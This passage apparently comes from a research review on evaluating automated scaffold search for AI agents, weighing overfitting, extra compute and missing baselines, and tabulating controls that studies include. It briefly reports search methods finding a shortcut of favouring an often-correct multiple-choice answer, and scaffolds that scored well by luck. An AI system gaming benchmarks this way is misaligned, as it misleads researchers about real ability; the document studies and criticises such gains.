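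They applied this to 21 cases with significant gains, covering three methods of scaffold search. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computing 14%. In multiple-choice mathematics, different methods found the same trick of favouring an answer that was often correct. In all five software cases, however, over half of the gain remained after both corrections. But in two of those five, the new scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks, so even a gain that survives both corrections may not carry over to new tasks. The split also depends on judgement about what counts as a shortcut.

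Simply giving a model more attempts is a surprisingly strong alternative to automated scaffold design. Gideoni and colleagues compared automatically designed scaffolds for competition mathematics with a plain majority vote over five or ten answers. At first, all the automated methods chose scaffolds that did worse than the vote on new problems, because they had picked scaffolds that scored well by luck on noisy tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses repeated sampling and step-by-step revision as baselines, with the same feedback and computing budget as the scaffold search. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that automated search does not consistently beat these baselines once the computation used by the search is counted.

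But extra computing can't explain every gain. *Self-Harness* (2026) kept the model, tools and budget fixed and still improved held-out scores in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was for GLM-5 on the AppWorld benchmark, from 44.4% to 85.0%. This is good evidence that scaffold design matters, but it doesn't show that GLM-5 gained an ability, because a well-chosen prompt might have produced the same gain.

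A claim of new ability therefore needs at least four controls, and published studies of agents include them unevenly:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Where studies include it |
|---|---|---|
| A well-prompted baseline | The starting agent lacked clear instructions | *Hyperagents*, through a hand-written grading prompt |
| Equal compute spent on repeated sampling | The new agent simply tries more often | Ding and colleagues; Gideoni and colleagues; *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* |
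| Correct output format | The baseline knew the answer but wrote it wrongly | *Hyperagents*, only in the run that started from a working grader |
| The best hand-built scaffold | People could already get as much from the model | *Hyperagents*; the Huxley-Gödel Machine; *Group-Evolving Agents*, but with a different model |

*Hyperagents* doesn't compare its main results with repeated sampling from a correctly formatted starting agent, so they don't show how well that sampling would have performed.

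A well-prompted baseline should have the same expert knowledge as the system it is compared with. Gideoni and colleagues ran one search method on a geometry problem with two prompts. The method matched the published result in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one with minimal hints. If the new system gets the hints and the baseline doesn't, the experiment partly measures the value of the hints.

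The hand-built scaffold has to run the same model as the system it is compared with. *Group-Evolving Agents* reports matching or beating the best human-designed coding agents, but those used GPT-5, while its own agents were running Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the end. Researchers should also try more than one hand-built scaffold. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) tested many designs on 12 pairs of models and problems. None was significantly better overall than a simple baseline, and the best design varied from pair to pair.
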